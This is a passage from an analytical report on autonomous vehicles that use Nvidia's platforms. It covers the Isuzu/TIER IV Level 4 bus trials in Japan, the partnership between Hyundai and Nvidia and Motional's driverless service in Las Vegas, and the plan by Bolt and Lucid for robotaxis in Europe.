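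One way to reduce the risk is to carry fewer passengers. Saitama allows at most 29 people on its Erga in automated mode. Kawasaki City's *KAWASAKI L4 Bus Project* lists a capacity of 24 for the Erga there. Both limits are less than half the electric model's capacity, which would be a problem on a busy route.

Boarding is another difficulty, because the bus has to stop close to the kerb, work out when the last passenger is on board, close its doors without catching anyone and pull back into traffic. The bus is also 10.7 metres long and almost 2.5 metres wide. A three-metre lane leaves about 25 centimetres on each side, so the bus usually has to enter the next lane to pass a parked car.

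Saitama's limits also exclude rain above 3 millimetres. A robotaxi company can suspend its service in bad weather, but passengers expect a scheduled bus to run. Until the software can handle heavier rain, the operator will need human drivers for wet days, which reduces the saving in staff.

### What each company supplies

Isuzu builds the bus, including the steering and brakes that the computer controls. TIER IV provides driving software based on Autoware, an open-source system. TIER IV (2026) said in the March statement that Thor runs that software and provides backup computing.

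The statement ties the bus more closely to Hyperion than Nvidia's own release does, because Isuzu and TIER IV said the buses would use the "DRIVE Hyperion computing platform". That still covers only the computer. The Ergas in recent trials had quite different sensors from Nvidia's standard set:

| Sensor | Electric Erga, Hiratsuka | Erga, Saitama | Full Hyperion set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 8 | 8 | 1 |
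| Radar | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Camera | 11 | 7 | 14 |

The Hiratsuka bus has eight more cameras for remote monitoring. Several lidars make sense on such a long vehicle because a single one on the roof could not detect a child standing beside the rear door. The buses with Thor may have different sensors, but Isuzu and TIER IV have not described them.

TIER IV designed its newer Autoware software to run on chips from different makers. It has also joined a University of Tokyo-led project to develop a chip for Level 4 driving, according to AutoTechInsight's *Tier IV joins program to develop Level 4 autonomous driving SoC*.

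### How Autoware divides up the driving

Shinpei Kato, TIER IV's founder and chief executive, began Autoware as a university project in 2015. Unlike Wayve's single network, its traditional design divides driving into modules. Suppose a bus is approaching its stop and finds a delivery van parked just before it:

1. **Sensing** collects the readings from the lidars, cameras and radars and puts them into a usable form.
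2. **Localisation** compares the lidar readings with a stored 3D map to find the bus's exact position.
3. **Perception** detects the van and the people waiting at the stop, and predicts how they will move.
4. **Planning** decides whether to wait or go around the van, then draws a path to the kerb using the lanes and stop lines on the map.
5. **Control** works out the steering, acceleration and braking needed to follow that path.
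6. **The vehicle interface** translates those commands into signals that the Erga's own electronics understand.

Needing a detailed map is less of a drawback for a bus than for a taxi, because someone only has to make and update a map of the bus's route. Autoware's modules also make faults easier to trace than in a single neural network. Engineers can use Autoware in another bus by keeping much of the software and adapting the parts that depend on the vehicle.

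The weakness is that planning can use only the information perception passes on. For example, a trial in Chigasaki, near Hiratsuka, used a MiCa, a small shuttle unrelated to the Erga. Chigasaki City reported that the bus could detect a stopped vehicle ahead and halt behind it, but could not reliably distinguish a parked vehicle from one waiting in a traffic jam. That distinction determines whether the bus should go around the vehicle or wait behind it.

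Learned planning may handle such cases better than hand-written rules. Kawasaki's buses used AI only to recognise objects and followed fixed rules to choose a path. In 2026 Kawasaki City decided to add AI that generates the path, hoping for smoother driving and less manual control. The city planned no public rides during the trial, from July 2026 to January 2027, because the new software has to learn the route first.

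TIER IV moved in the same direction in July 2025, when it announced an end-to-end design for Autoware and plans to demonstrate it at 50 places in Japan. If learned networks take over more of the work, Autoware will become harder to check, like Wayve's software.

### What TIER IV wants from Alpamayo and Cosmos

On 19 March, TIER IV (2026) said it was adding two families of Nvidia's AI models to its software and development tools.

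Alpamayo 1, the 10-billion-parameter driving model, is meant to give Autoware a "reasoning layer" for complicated scenes, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. TIER IV also expects its written reasoning to make decisions easier to trace. That benefit is doubtful, since Manalu and colleagues found that the path chosen by the next version, Alpamayo 1.5, hardly depended on its explanation. Alpamayo may also be too large for a bus's computer. TIER IV has shown it working on data from real vehicles, but does not appear to have announced a passenger service that uses it.

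Cosmos is for development and does not drive the bus. TIER IV is connecting it to Co-MLOps, a platform on which companies share driving data, and plans to use three of its models:

- **Cosmos-Predict** creates scenes that cameras rarely record, such as a person falling into the road at a bus stop.
- **Cosmos-Transfer** changes the conditions in labelled recordings, for example by adding snow or turning day into night. The van stays where it was, so the existing labels can remain usable.
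- **Cosmos-Reason** searches and summarises large collections of driving video.

Simulated rain could help train the Erga bus, which currently cannot drive itself in anything heavier than light rain. But realistic video does not necessarily show how rain affects the bus's eight lidar sensors, so engineers would still need to test it in real rain.

### What "deployment" meant in March

Isuzu and TIER IV's driverless buses appear to be still in development. ZigWheels' *Isuzu unveils level-4 autonomous driving bus based on ERGA platform* described them as "not in use just yet", and the March statement says that they "will feature" Thor. TIER IV's partnership page, *Isuzu*, describes Level 4-compatible vehicles as a work in progress. However, Kato said in the March statement that safe and scalable public transport "is no longer a goal – it is a reality", and Leggett's (2026) *Isuzu deploys Level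 4 autonomous buses* repeated the claim of deployment.

Isuzu aims to start commercial Level 4 operation by the end of fiscal 2027 (March 2028). Isuzu spokesman Yoshiki Yashiro said of the electric Erga, "We will start using [it] from 2027. So there will be no driver", according to KatadataOTO's *Isuzu Begins Testing Autonomous Erga EV, Set for 2027 Introduction*. The bus was operating at Level 2 at the time.

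Hiratsuka and Kawasaki are also aiming for fiscal 2027. Under the transport ministry's draft rules for 2026, a local authority could receive up to 400 million yen (about $2.7 million at 150 yen to the dollar) if it published a plan to reach Level 4 on the whole route by fiscal 2027. If it missed the target, it would have to repay part of the money. This gives cities a reason to name 2027 even if their engineers would have chosen a different date, so the shared target is weaker evidence that the date is realistic. Saitama's target for full Level 4 service on its main route is fiscal 2030.

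### The Hiratsuka trials

Hiratsuka has tested Ergas on the same loop, from the south exit of Hiratsuka station to Sumiredaira and back, for three winters. All three trials were at Level 2, with a driver at the wheel.

| Dates | Bus | Passengers | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January to 2 February 2024 | Diesel Erga | No public rides | Remote monitoring and links to some traffic signals |
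| 24–26 December 2024 and 8–20 January 2025 | Diesel Erga | Public rides from 9 January | Automatic departure from stops, and steering around parked vehicles on part of the route |
| 16–26 December 2025 and 8–21 January 2026 | Electric Erga | Paying passengers | Driving after dark, AI control of the doors, and steering around parked vehicles on almost all of the route |

The first trial's dates come from a transport ministry list, and the second's come from Hiratsuka's report on that trial's results. Under the plan for the second trial, the driver would steer when necessary and drive manually through the roundabout outside the station.

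For the third trial, Hiratsuka City scheduled seven runs of about 25 minutes a day for 20 days, a total of 140 runs and about 600 km. By the formula used for Wayve's cars, 600 km without a serious crash would show with 95% confidence only that such crashes happen less than once in about 200 km. A trial this short is useful for finding faults, but it cannot show that the bus is safe without a driver.

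The share of the distance a bus drives itself can also make it look more capable than it is. Chigasaki's shuttle drove itself for 98.3% of the distance in February 2026, which beat the city's target, but staff still intervened 102 times in 637 km, or about once every 6 km. At that rate, a bus on Hiratsuka's loop would need help on roughly two trips out of three. The Erga is a different vehicle with different software, so its rate could be better or worse. Some interventions may have been for convenience, but a driverless bus would have to handle those situations too.

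For fiscal 2026, Hiratsuka City planned to continue the trials, prepare for Level 4 approval around fiscal 2027 and work on a new design for the station roundabout. As of early December 2026, the city does not appear to have announced an approval or a driverless run. The last two winters' runs began in the second half of December, so the next round may not have started yet. The three completed trials ended before the March announcement, and Isuzu and TIER IV do not appear to have said that those buses used Thor, so the results provide little evidence about Hyperion.

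### Japan's two approvals for Level 4

TIER IV has been through the approval process with other buses. In March 2025, it obtained Level 4 certification for a bus in Komatsu, on Japan's west coast. TIER IV (2025) announced that the certificate covers the whole route from Komatsu station to the airport, but only one section of the way back. The bus may therefore need a human driver for the rest of the return trip.

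Certification was only the first of two steps:

| Approval | Law | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle certification | Road Transport Vehicle Act | The transport ministry | Whether the automated system is safe in stated conditions, such as a particular route, speed and weather |
| Operating permit | Road Traffic Act | The prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police | How the operator will run and monitor the bus and respond to accidents |

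With both approvals, an operator can run the bus without a driver, although someone must still monitor it on board or remotely. TIER IV secured a Level 4 permit in Nagano Prefecture in January 2025, so it knows what the authorities require. But the approvals apply to particular vehicles and conditions, so the Erga will need its own. Hiratsuka used its third trial to collect data for them.

The city of Saga, in southern Japan, is running a bus between its main station and a sports park until 22 December 2026. バスマガジン's *全区間レベル4相当で初の有償運行！ 佐賀の自動運転バスが社会実装へ前進!!* (2026) describes it as a paid trial that is "Level 4-equivalent" along the whole route. Passengers can't tell from that phrase, or from Nvidia's "Level 4-ready", whether a bus has permission to run without a driver.

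### TIER IV and the city bus in Munich

TIER IV is taking Autoware to Germany. On 15 October 2026, it announced a research centre with the Technical University of Munich (TUM) (TIER IV, 2026). Six days later, it said it and TUM would bring Hyperion to Level 4 driving in Germany (TIER IV, 2026).

The centre's first public-transport work is on a full-size city bus, in a project called RISE. The German manufacturer MAN is fitting the bus with steering and brakes that a computer can control, while TUM chooses the sensors and adapts Autoware to the bus and Munich's streets. According to TIER IV (2026), the partners plan to test the bus on closed ground, then run it on routes of MVG, the city's transport company, with safety staff on board. The federal transport ministry is supporting the work, which has a three-year budget of 20 million euros.

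It is unclear whether the bus will use Hyperion. TIER IV's October announcement was about Hyperion, but its November account of who supplies what on the bus mentions only MAN and TUM. If the bus gets Nvidia's computer, RISE will test whether TIER IV can move the same chip and software from an Isuzu bus to another maker's.

MAN has a second automated bus project in Munich, MINGA, which uses software from another developer, Adastec. MAN plans to launch a Level 4 vehicle in the next decade, according to Sustainable Bus' *MAN teams up with Adastec to launch automated Lion's City E pilot*. MAN's driverless passenger buses will therefore probably arrive years after the date Isuzu has set for the Erga.

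## Hyundai, Kia and their robotaxi company Motional

Hyundai Motor Group, which includes Hyundai and Kia, appears to be the only vehicle maker in Nvidia's March announcements whose own robotaxi company, Motional, sells driverless rides to the public. Motional opened the service in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026. But it uses its own driving software, and nobody appears to have linked its current cars to Hyperion. The group's agreement with Nvidia is mainly about driver assistance that should reach customers in ordinary Hyundais and Kias in 2028.

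### One agreement to buy and one to talk

Nvidia dates its partnership with Hyundai Motor Group to 2015. In *Hyundai Motor, Kia and NVIDIA Expand Strategic Partnership for Next-Generation Autonomous Driving* (2026), the group said it "will integrate" Nvidia's technology for driving automation at Level 2 and above in selected models. For Motional, it promised only to "advance discussions" with Nvidia about new technology for Level 4 robotaxis. Nvidia likewise promised to "explore" wider work with Motional.

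Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented Hyundai in his GTC keynote as a partner for robotaxi-ready vehicles. The written announcements don't support that description of the Hyundai and Kia cars that will use Nvidia's technology for driver assistance. The only robotaxis in the agreement are Motional's, and Motional had not committed to using Hyperion in them. The companies gave no monetary value, vehicle count or date for either the driver-assistance or the robotaxi part of the agreement.

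Hyundai also made clear that it did not want to depend on Nvidia permanently. The group said it "aims to fully internalize" self-driving technology, meaning master it itself, and would continue its own projects in parallel. It contributes its vehicle architecture and the data from its cars, while Nvidia contributes computers, driving software and tools for training AI models. Neither company appears to have said whether Nvidia may use Hyundai's data to improve the models it sells to other carmakers. That matters because Hyundai could change its chip supplier more easily than it could take back what Nvidia had learned from its data.

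### Nvidia's software in 2028, Hyundai's own in 2029

Hyundai Motor Group announced the timing of its self-driving plans on 11 September 2026, at an event at 42dot, its driving-software subsidiary. 김 (2026) reports in *2028년 엔비디아, 2029년 자체 '아트리아 AI'…현대차그룹, 자율주행 '투트랙' 양산 속도전* that Hyundai will put Nvidia's computers and driving software into its new vehicle architecture in 2028. In 2029 it plans to introduce Atria AI, an end-to-end driving system that 42dot is developing with the group's vehicle-platform division.

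| | Nvidia's system | Atria AI | Motional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Nvidia's | Hyundai's own | Motional's own |
| First use | Highways in the first half of 2028, city streets in the second half | Second half of 2029 | Driverless rides since December 2026 |
| Level | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Who watches the road | The driver | The driver | Nobody in the car |

Hyundai calls the highway version "Level 2+" and the city version "Level 2++" (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group targets hands-free urban driving by 2029*). Drivers can take their hands off the wheel with either, but the city version is no closer to Level 3 than the highway version. Hyundai does not appear to have named a vehicle model that will use either Nvidia's system or Atria AI.

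The 2029 date looks like a delay. Early in 2026 Yoo Ji-han, head of the group's self-driving development centre, said engineers were developing Atria AI for driver assistance in mass-produced cars in 2026 or 2027, according to Financial News (2026). Park Min-woo, head of both 42dot and the vehicle-platform division, described the later date as a strategic choice. He said the group could move faster but did not want to rush an immature system, and would use Nvidia's technology in the meantime.

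Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, told reporters on 3 December that "it is true that we are lagging behind" Tesla and Chinese carmakers, according to *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (Nam, 2026). He blamed slow cooperation between hardware and software engineers, who thought differently, and said the group could catch up in about two years.

The day before Chung spoke, Hyundai failed a driving test it had to pass before a road trial in the Gwangju area of South Korea. A state institute ran the test, and Hyundai has had to postpone the trial, according to *Hyundai's 2-track self-driving bid risks losing control of software future* (Lee, 2026). The cars were probably running Atria AI, since Asia Business Daily's *'Atria AI' with 400 Trillion Calculations per Second Races to Catch Up* reported in May that the system would collect data in Gwangju.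 Hyundai had planned to start a Level 4 trial there by the end of 2026.

An industry official told Lee that using Nvidia as a stopgap is pragmatic but that foreign rivals may pull further ahead in the meantime. The official also thought Hyundai could use its factories and sales network to roll out a good system quickly once it had one. If Atria AI is delayed again, the group will have to rely on Nvidia's driving software for longer than it intends.

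### How the fleet-data cycle would work

Hyundai and Nvidia both describe the partnership as a cycle in which cars collect data, the data improves the software, and the improved software goes back into the cars. NVIDIA (2026) lists the stages as collection, training, simulation, validation and deployment. Suppose a customer's Hyundai comes up to roadworks where temporary yellow lines cross the old white ones. The system follows the white lines, and the driver has to correct the steering:

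1. **Collection.** The car saves the sensor readings from the seconds around the correction and sends them to Hyundai.
2. **Training.** Engineers find similar recordings from other cars and retrain the driving model on them, so that it learns to follow the yellow lines.
3. **Simulation.** The new model drives through digital versions of these roadworks and many variations, such as rain or a lorry that hides the lines.
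4. **Validation.** Engineers check the new model on real computers and test cars. They also repeat the tests that earlier versions passed.
5. **Deployment.** Hyundai sends the new version to customers' cars, which start looking for the next problem.

According to Financial News (2026), the group plans to collect data and fix problems around the clock under a scheme it calls "Follow the Sun". Staff in South Korea will do this work during their day, and it will move to another country at night.

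Hyundai is collecting very little data for now. It did not disclose its total distance driven, but Lee reported in September that it had about 40 cars dedicated to collecting data. If each drives 200 kilometres a day, they cover about 3 million kilometres a year. Waymo had accumulated about 160 million kilometres by mid-2025, and Tesla about 7 billion miles (11 billion kilometres) by the end of that year.

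Customers' cars would give Hyundai much more driving data. Hyundai and Kia sell more than 7 million vehicles a year, and if 500,000 of them each recorded 10,000 kilometres a year, they would record 5 billion kilometres in total. At that rate Hyundai would pass Tesla's 2025 total in a little over two years. Jeong Seong-gyun, who leads a group working on Atria AI, said Hyundai could overtake its competitors in data within five years of starting mass production. But competitors will keep collecting data too. BYD's cars record about 200 million kilometres a day, so they would record 5 billion kilometres in 25 days.

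### Can driver-assistance data help a robotaxi?

The Korea Times (2026) reported in June that Hyundai is connecting data from Hyundai, Kia, 42dot and Motional in what it calls a "data union". Park said the group would use data from its partnerships to improve its own end-to-end model, according to Asia Business Daily. The group has also considered combining Motional's models with Atria AI.

The best reason to expect a benefit is that dangerous events are rare, and a larger fleet would encounter more of them. Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry in front of a car once every 5 million kilometres. Motional's cars have driven about 1.6 million kilometres in Las Vegas, so they have probably never encountered this there. A fleet that covers 5 billion kilometres would encounter it about 1,000 times.

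Several things limit how much of this a Level 4 system can use:

- **Sensors.** Atria AI relies on cameras and radar, while Motional's cars also have lidar. A recording without lidar cannot directly teach a network how the mattress appears to a lidar sensor.
- **Roads.** The first Nvidia-based cars will offer hands-free driving on highways, which Motional's service does not use. The city version due later in 2028 should produce more relevant data.
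- **The driver.** When a driver takes over, the recording shows what the driver did next. It cannot show whether the software would have recovered or crashed, and that is what a Level 4 developer most needs to know.
- **Missing tasks.** A privately owned car does not practise picking up strangers at a casino, asking remote staff for advice or finding somewhere safe to stop after a fault.

Hyundai is trying to reduce the first problem. Lee reported that the group is standardising the sensors at Hyundai, Kia, 42dot and Motional around Hyperion 10. If two cars have the same cameras in similar positions, a model can learn from both with less data conversion. The standardisation is the clearest sign that the group is adopting Hyperion's design and not just buying Nvidia's chips and software. It is unclear how this plan fits with Atria AI, since Hyperion includes a lidar.

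Tesla collected its data mostly from customers' cars and now offers driverless rides in eight cities, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026), so a company that starts with driver assistance can reach Level 4. Waymo operates in 15 cities, though it had about a seventieth of Tesla's distance in the totals above, so a huge customer fleet isn't necessary for Level 4. These figures don't measure how much Tesla's fleet helped.

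CFi.CN's *Motional AI加持现代制造 加速Robotaxi规模化* (2026) reports that Motional also shares data with Hyundai's driver-assistance division. Robotaxi recordings may be especially useful for the city system because they come from busy streets and a full set of sensors.

### Motional's halt and redesign

Hyundai and the car-parts company Aptiv founded Motional, a joint venture based in Boston, in 2020. By August 2022 its robotaxi, a version of Hyundai's electric Ioniq 5, was carrying Lyft passengers in Las Vegas with safety operators on board. Motional (2022) planned to go driverless in 2023 and then expand to several American cities. It announced the same target when it joined Uber's network.

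Motional missed the target. Its early system could operate safely but cost too much to expand profitably, according to CFi.CN. Aptiv stopped funding the company in early 2024, and Hyundai invested another $1 billion and took majority ownership. In May 2024, Motional paused its commercial service and cut about 40% of its staff, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026). Several rounds of cuts reduced the workforce from a peak of about 1,400 to fewer than 600, according to TechCrunch's *Motional puts AI at center of robotaxi reboot as it targets 2026*.

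Motional used the pause to rebuild its software. It replaced separate programs with an end-to-end system (Indian Autos Blog, *Motional Targets Fully Driverless Robotaxi Launch in Las Vegas*, 2026). Motional calls its models Large Driving Models and hopes they will adapt to new cities with less work.

This is broadly the same approach as Wayve's, and it makes faults harder to trace in the same way. To address that problem, researchers from Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Concept-Wrapper Network, a method for making a deep-learning system easier to interpret, in a paper in *Nature*, according to Motional's *Put to the Test*.

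### Driverless rides in Las Vegas

Motional relaunched its robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas on 13 March 2026, three days before Nvidia's announcement, with safety operators at the wheel. In *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*, Motional's chief executive, Major (2026), called this a "supervised service phase" and said the company had given more than 130,000 public rides in total. Motional removed the operators on 2 December, as it had promised to do by the end of the year.

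Customers who order an ordinary Uber in Las Vegas may get a Motional robotaxi at the same fare. They can switch to a car with a human driver, or set a preference that makes a robotaxi more likely. Motional has no app of its own, so passengers in the city can now book its cars only through Uber. The cars serve pick-up points on the Strip, downtown and at the Town Square shopping district, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026).

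The service started with fewer than two dozen cars, which do not go to the airport or use highways, according to AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports. Remote staff can advise a car, for example to avoid a certain road, but Motional says they do not steer it, so the service still fits Level 4.

Motional says its cars have driven more than 1 million miles autonomously in Las Vegas. That total includes trips with safety operators, and the company has not disclosed how many miles the cars drove without one aboard. Even a million driverless miles would be too few to show much about the risk of fatal crashes, because American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven.

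Before the launch, the inspection company TÜV SÜD reviewed Motional's safety case against an industry best-practice standard. Hyundai and Uber also carried out reviews, although both have a commercial interest in the service. Nam notes that the Ioniq 5 has top American crash-test ratings, but these measure how well the car protects people in a crash and don't assess its self-driving system.

In August, Nevada approved permits for up to 7,000 robotaxis, shared among several companies, in the county that includes Las Vegas, so permits are not what limits growth. Motional plans to expand in the city in 2027 but says faster growth depends on cheaper sensors and computers and on a new vehicle platform with Hyundai. Major declined to name the next cities, TechSpot reported.

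### Whose technology the robotaxis use

The driving software and sensors in the Las Vegas cars are Motional's own, according to TechSpot. Hyundai builds the vehicle and installs the self-driving hardware on its assembly line. It is less clear who makes the computer that runs the software.

The Ioniq 5 robotaxi probably doesn't use Hyperion, since it was already carrying passengers in 2022, about three years before Nvidia introduced Hyperion 10. Motional may have changed the computer since, but in March 2026 both Hyundai and Nvidia still described Nvidia's new technology for the robotaxis as something to discuss. The December launch therefore shows that Motional can run a driverless service, but it isn't evidence that Hyperion can support one.

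Motional's next platform is a better candidate for Hyperion. It needs cheaper sensors and computers, and Hyundai wants the whole group to use sensors based on Hyperion 10. If large numbers of ordinary Hyundais and Kias use the same parts, those parts should become cheaper for the robotaxis too. Motional could then run its own software on Nvidia's hardware, as Nuro does in the Lucid Gravity. Neither company appears to have announced such a plan.

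### Hyundai also builds cars for Waymo

Hyundai's largest known robotaxi order comes from Waymo, a competitor of Motional. In September 2026, Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said the company's Georgia factory would build tens of thousands of Ioniq 5 robotaxis for Waymo, according to *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown is building tens of thousands of robotaxis* (Popa, 2026). Hyundai supplies the car with backup steering and brakes, and Waymo installs its own self-driving system at a plant in Arizona.

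Muñoz said that building robotaxis was already profitable, but Major has described running a profitable Level 4 service as a problem the industry has not solved. The Waymo order lets Hyundai earn money from driverless cars before Motional does, without waiting for Atria AI or Nvidia. It also strengthens Waymo, which competes with Motional for passengers in Las Vegas and began charging for driverless rides there in September.

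## Bolt and its plan for 25,000 Lucid robotaxis in Europe

Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company, plans to put at least 25,000 driverless Lucid cars on European roads. Lucid would build them around Hyperion, and Nvidia would supply the driving software. The work is due to start in Madrid in 2027, with cars that collect data and carry no passengers. Bolt has not placed a firm order, and Lucid does not yet sell any model built on the platform it intends to use.

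### From one sentence in March to a fleet plan

Nvidia's 16 March release mentioned Bolt in one sentence, along with Grab and Lyft. Bolt and Nvidia gave more detail in a separate announcement. Awan (2026), in *Bolt and Nvidia partner on AI foundation for scaling AVs in Europe*, reported that Bolt would use data from its ride-hailing and car-sharing fleets to develop a self-driving system with Nvidia's models and simulation tools. The system would run on Hyperion with two Thor chips. The companies did not name a carmaker or city, or give a fleet size.

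*Lucid and Bolt to deploy 25,000 autonomous EVs across Europe* (Lambert, 2026) reports that on September 17 the two companies said they would develop a Level 4 vehicle together and expected it to use Hyperion. Bolt will set the requirements for the vehicle, its software, its safety and the passenger experience. *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles across Europe* (Browning, 2026) describes the deal as Bolt's largest for self-driving vehicles so far. The 25,000 vehicles would be a quarter of the 100,000 self-driving vehicles Bolt wants on its platform by 2035.

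The September plan did not include a driving-software supplier. Bolt said it would bring in partners for that later. Hyperion can run several developers' software, so the choice was open. On 21 October, Bolt picked Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*).

That choice gives Nvidia a larger role than the March announcement suggested. In March, Bolt described Nvidia's models and tools as inputs to a "European-led" system. It now plans to use Nvidia's complete driving software and adapt it with Nvidia's help.

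### What is binding

*Lucid shares jump on Bolt robotaxi deal, but gaps remain* (Holloway, 2026) reports that the September agreement contains no firm order. Bolt and Lucid do not appear to have published a price, a delivery schedule or a penalty for backing out. Lucid's shares rose anyway, so the announcement benefited the company before it had sold Bolt any cars.

Lucid's earlier robotaxi deal, with Uber, is a useful comparison:

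| | Bolt | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Planned vehicles | At least 25,000 | 20,000 or more |
| Period | No known delivery dates | Six years |
| Money | No known investment in Lucid | $300 million investment |
| Vehicle | Midsize platform, model not named | Gravity, already on sale |
| Driving software | Nvidia's | Nuro's |
| Latest known step | Choice of driving software, October 2026 | Start of driverless tests in the Bay Area, November 2026 |

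Uber's figure of 20,000 cars is also a target. Announcing that deal, Lucid (2025) wrote that Uber "aims to deploy" them. But the cars exist, and Uber has invested in the programme.

Bolt would also need a lot of capital, because it intends to own and operate the fleet. In ordinary ride-hailing, drivers usually bring or rent their own cars, so the company can add thousands of cars without buying any. At an assumed 50,000 euros each, 25,000 robotaxis would cost 1.25 billion euros, not counting depots, chargers, cleaning and remote staff. Bolt has good reason not to order the cars yet, because it would bear the loss if they stood idle while it waited for approval.

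### A car that Lucid has yet to launch

Lucid's Midsize platform is a set of shared parts for cars smaller and cheaper than the Gravity. Lucid (2026) announced in March that the platform would have three models, the first two called Cosmos and Earth. It also showed Lunar, a concept for a purpose-built robotaxi on the same platform. Lucid later delayed the Cosmos to 2027, announcing the change about six weeks before the Bolt deal.

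Bolt has not said which Lucid model will go to Madrid. If it is the Cosmos, another delay to that car could hold up data collection. Bolt could start with the Gravity, whose robotaxi version already uses Thor, but the two cars differ in size and shape, so their cameras would sit at different heights and angles. Engineers would then have to convert some of the data or collect it again.

Bolt will also compete with Uber for Lucid's output. In March, Lucid was in advanced talks to supply Uber with Midsize vehicles on a scale similar to the Gravity programme. If that means another 20,000, Lucid would have to build about 65,000 robotaxis for the two companies. It made only about 18,000 cars in total in 2025.

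The platform does have one advantage for Bolt, which is that some of the work of fitting Nvidia's computer and software to the car should happen whether or not Bolt places an order. Lucid had already decided in October 2025 to put Thor in its future midsize cars for private buyers, starting with driver assistance and aiming for Level 4, both using Nvidia technology (Lucid, 2025). Nuro's progress with the Gravity will help Bolt less, because it can show that Lucid's robotaxi hardware works but not that Nvidia's software can drive it.

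### What has to happen after Madrid

Only the first step in Bolt's plan has a date, and it is just a year:

1. **Data collection.** Cars record real driving in Madrid from 2027, if regulators agree.
2. **Adaptation.** Bolt and Nvidia tune the software for European roads.
3. **Validation.** They gather evidence that the adapted software is safe in the finished car.
4. **Expansion.** Bolt takes the programme to its next markets.

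Bolt operates in more than 850 cities, and its trip records can show which streets are busy and where passengers wait. But an ordinary ride-hailing car lacks most of Hyperion's sensors, so Bolt needs cars with the right sensors to record data such as what a radar detects when a scooter comes out from behind a parked van.

The software will also have to follow different traffic rules, and a habit that is safe in one country can cause a crash in another. At an American four-way stop, the first car to arrive goes first. At an unmarked junction in Madrid or Berlin, a driver normally gives way to traffic from the right, regardless of who arrived first. In much of the United States, drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in Germany they may do so only where a sign permits it. Nvidia trained the first Alpamayo model on driving from 25 countries, so European streets may not be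 entirely new to its software.

Validation is likely to take much longer than collecting the first data. If 50 cars each drove themselves 200 kilometres a day for a year without a serious crash, the formula used for Wayve's cars would show with 95% confidence only that such crashes happen less than once in about 1.2 million kilometres. Kilometres driven by a human would not count. Bolt and Nvidia will have to rely heavily on simulation and show that it is realistic.

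Bolt's recordings also fall under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, because the cameras capture faces and number plates in public. Bolt has promised to process its fleet data with "privacy-preserving mechanisms". Blurring faces is a common one, but it can remove useful information, such as whether a pedestrian has noticed the car.

Reports differ slightly on what comes after Madrid. Lambert names Germany and France as the next key markets. 凤凰网 and Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* mention only Germany, and Potter adds that the move depends on the Madrid phase going well. Germany is the safer guess for the second country. None of the reports appears to give a date for the first passenger.

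### Why Bolt wants to choose the software itself

A ride-hailing company can get robotaxis more easily by letting another company handle the driving. Motional, for example, supplies cars and software to Uber's network in Las Vegas, and Uber finds the passengers. But a developer with good driving software may not need the network for long. Waymo takes bookings through its own app in many of its cities. If most taxis became driverless and their developers all did the same, Bolt would have little left to sell.

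Bolt chose the driving software itself, which makes it harder for a supplier to bypass the company. It plans to put the Alpamayo Stack in cars from several manufacturers, starting with Lucid. Bolt could then adapt the software to Madrid's streets once and reuse much of that work in every car it runs there. It could also push carmakers for lower prices, since it could drop one that charged too much and keep the software.

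Moving the software between vehicles would still take work. A van's cameras sit higher than a small car's, its body blocks more of their view of the road, and its stopping distance is different. Hyperion's standard computer and sensors reduce the differences, but Bolt would have to test each model separately. A fault in the shared software could also take every manufacturer's vehicles out of service at once.

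This strategy shifts some of Bolt's dependence from carmakers to Nvidia. Jevgeni Kabanov, who heads Bolt's self-driving work, said in March that the partnership would leave Bolt with "full control over our data and technology". Engadget's *NVIDIA and Bolt team up for European robotaxis* points out that Nvidia gains access to Bolt's driving data. Bolt could still control that data if the contract limits what Nvidia may do with it, but the companies do not appear to have published the terms. Kabanov's claim about technology is harder to reconcile with the October decision, because Nvidia now supplies the driving software as well as the chips and safety software.

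### Stellantis and Pony.ai

Bolt also has a partnership with Stellantis, the group that owns Peugeot, Fiat and Opel. According to Just Auto, Stellantis is offering Bolt two vehicles prepared for Level 4: the eK0, a medium-sized van, and STLA Small, a small-car platform. The partners planned to start tests in Europe in 2026 and set 2029 as their first production target (All About Industries' *Autonomous Driving Partnership With Bolt*).

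The tests have started in Luxembourg, with the Chinese developer Pony.ai as the third partner. *Bolt, Pony.ai and Stellantis launch AV pilot in Luxembourg* (Vimal, 2026) reported the launch in June. Bolt therefore had a test programme with another company several months before it chose Nvidia's software, and that programme is further along than the one in Madrid. It gives Bolt experience of running self-driving cars and a possible alternative if Nvidia's software disappoints.

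Bolt and Stellantis also plan a pilot in north-western Greater Paris in 2028. It would cover up to five municipalities at first and might later reach about 30, with commercial operation by 2030 if the authorities approve, according to EconoTimes' *Bolt and Stellantis Target 2028 Start for Greater Paris Autonomous Pilot*. It is unclear whose software would drive the vehicles. It could be Nvidia's or Wayve's, since both companies are working with Stellantis and the French government to bring self-driving cars to France, as Popa (2026) reported that same week in *Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia team up with France on self-driving cars*.

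The Paris schedule, the best available guide to how fast Bolt expects to move, allows two years between a pilot and a commercial service. If the Lucid cars follow a similar schedule after data collection in 2027, a large paid service before 2030 looks unlikely. Bolt would then have about five years to reach 100,000 vehicles, an average of 20,000 a year.

### Approvals in Madrid and Germany

Bolt would need more than one permit to run its robotaxis across Europe. The EU sets common rules for approving vehicles, but national and local authorities decide how those vehicles may operate on their roads and carry passengers.

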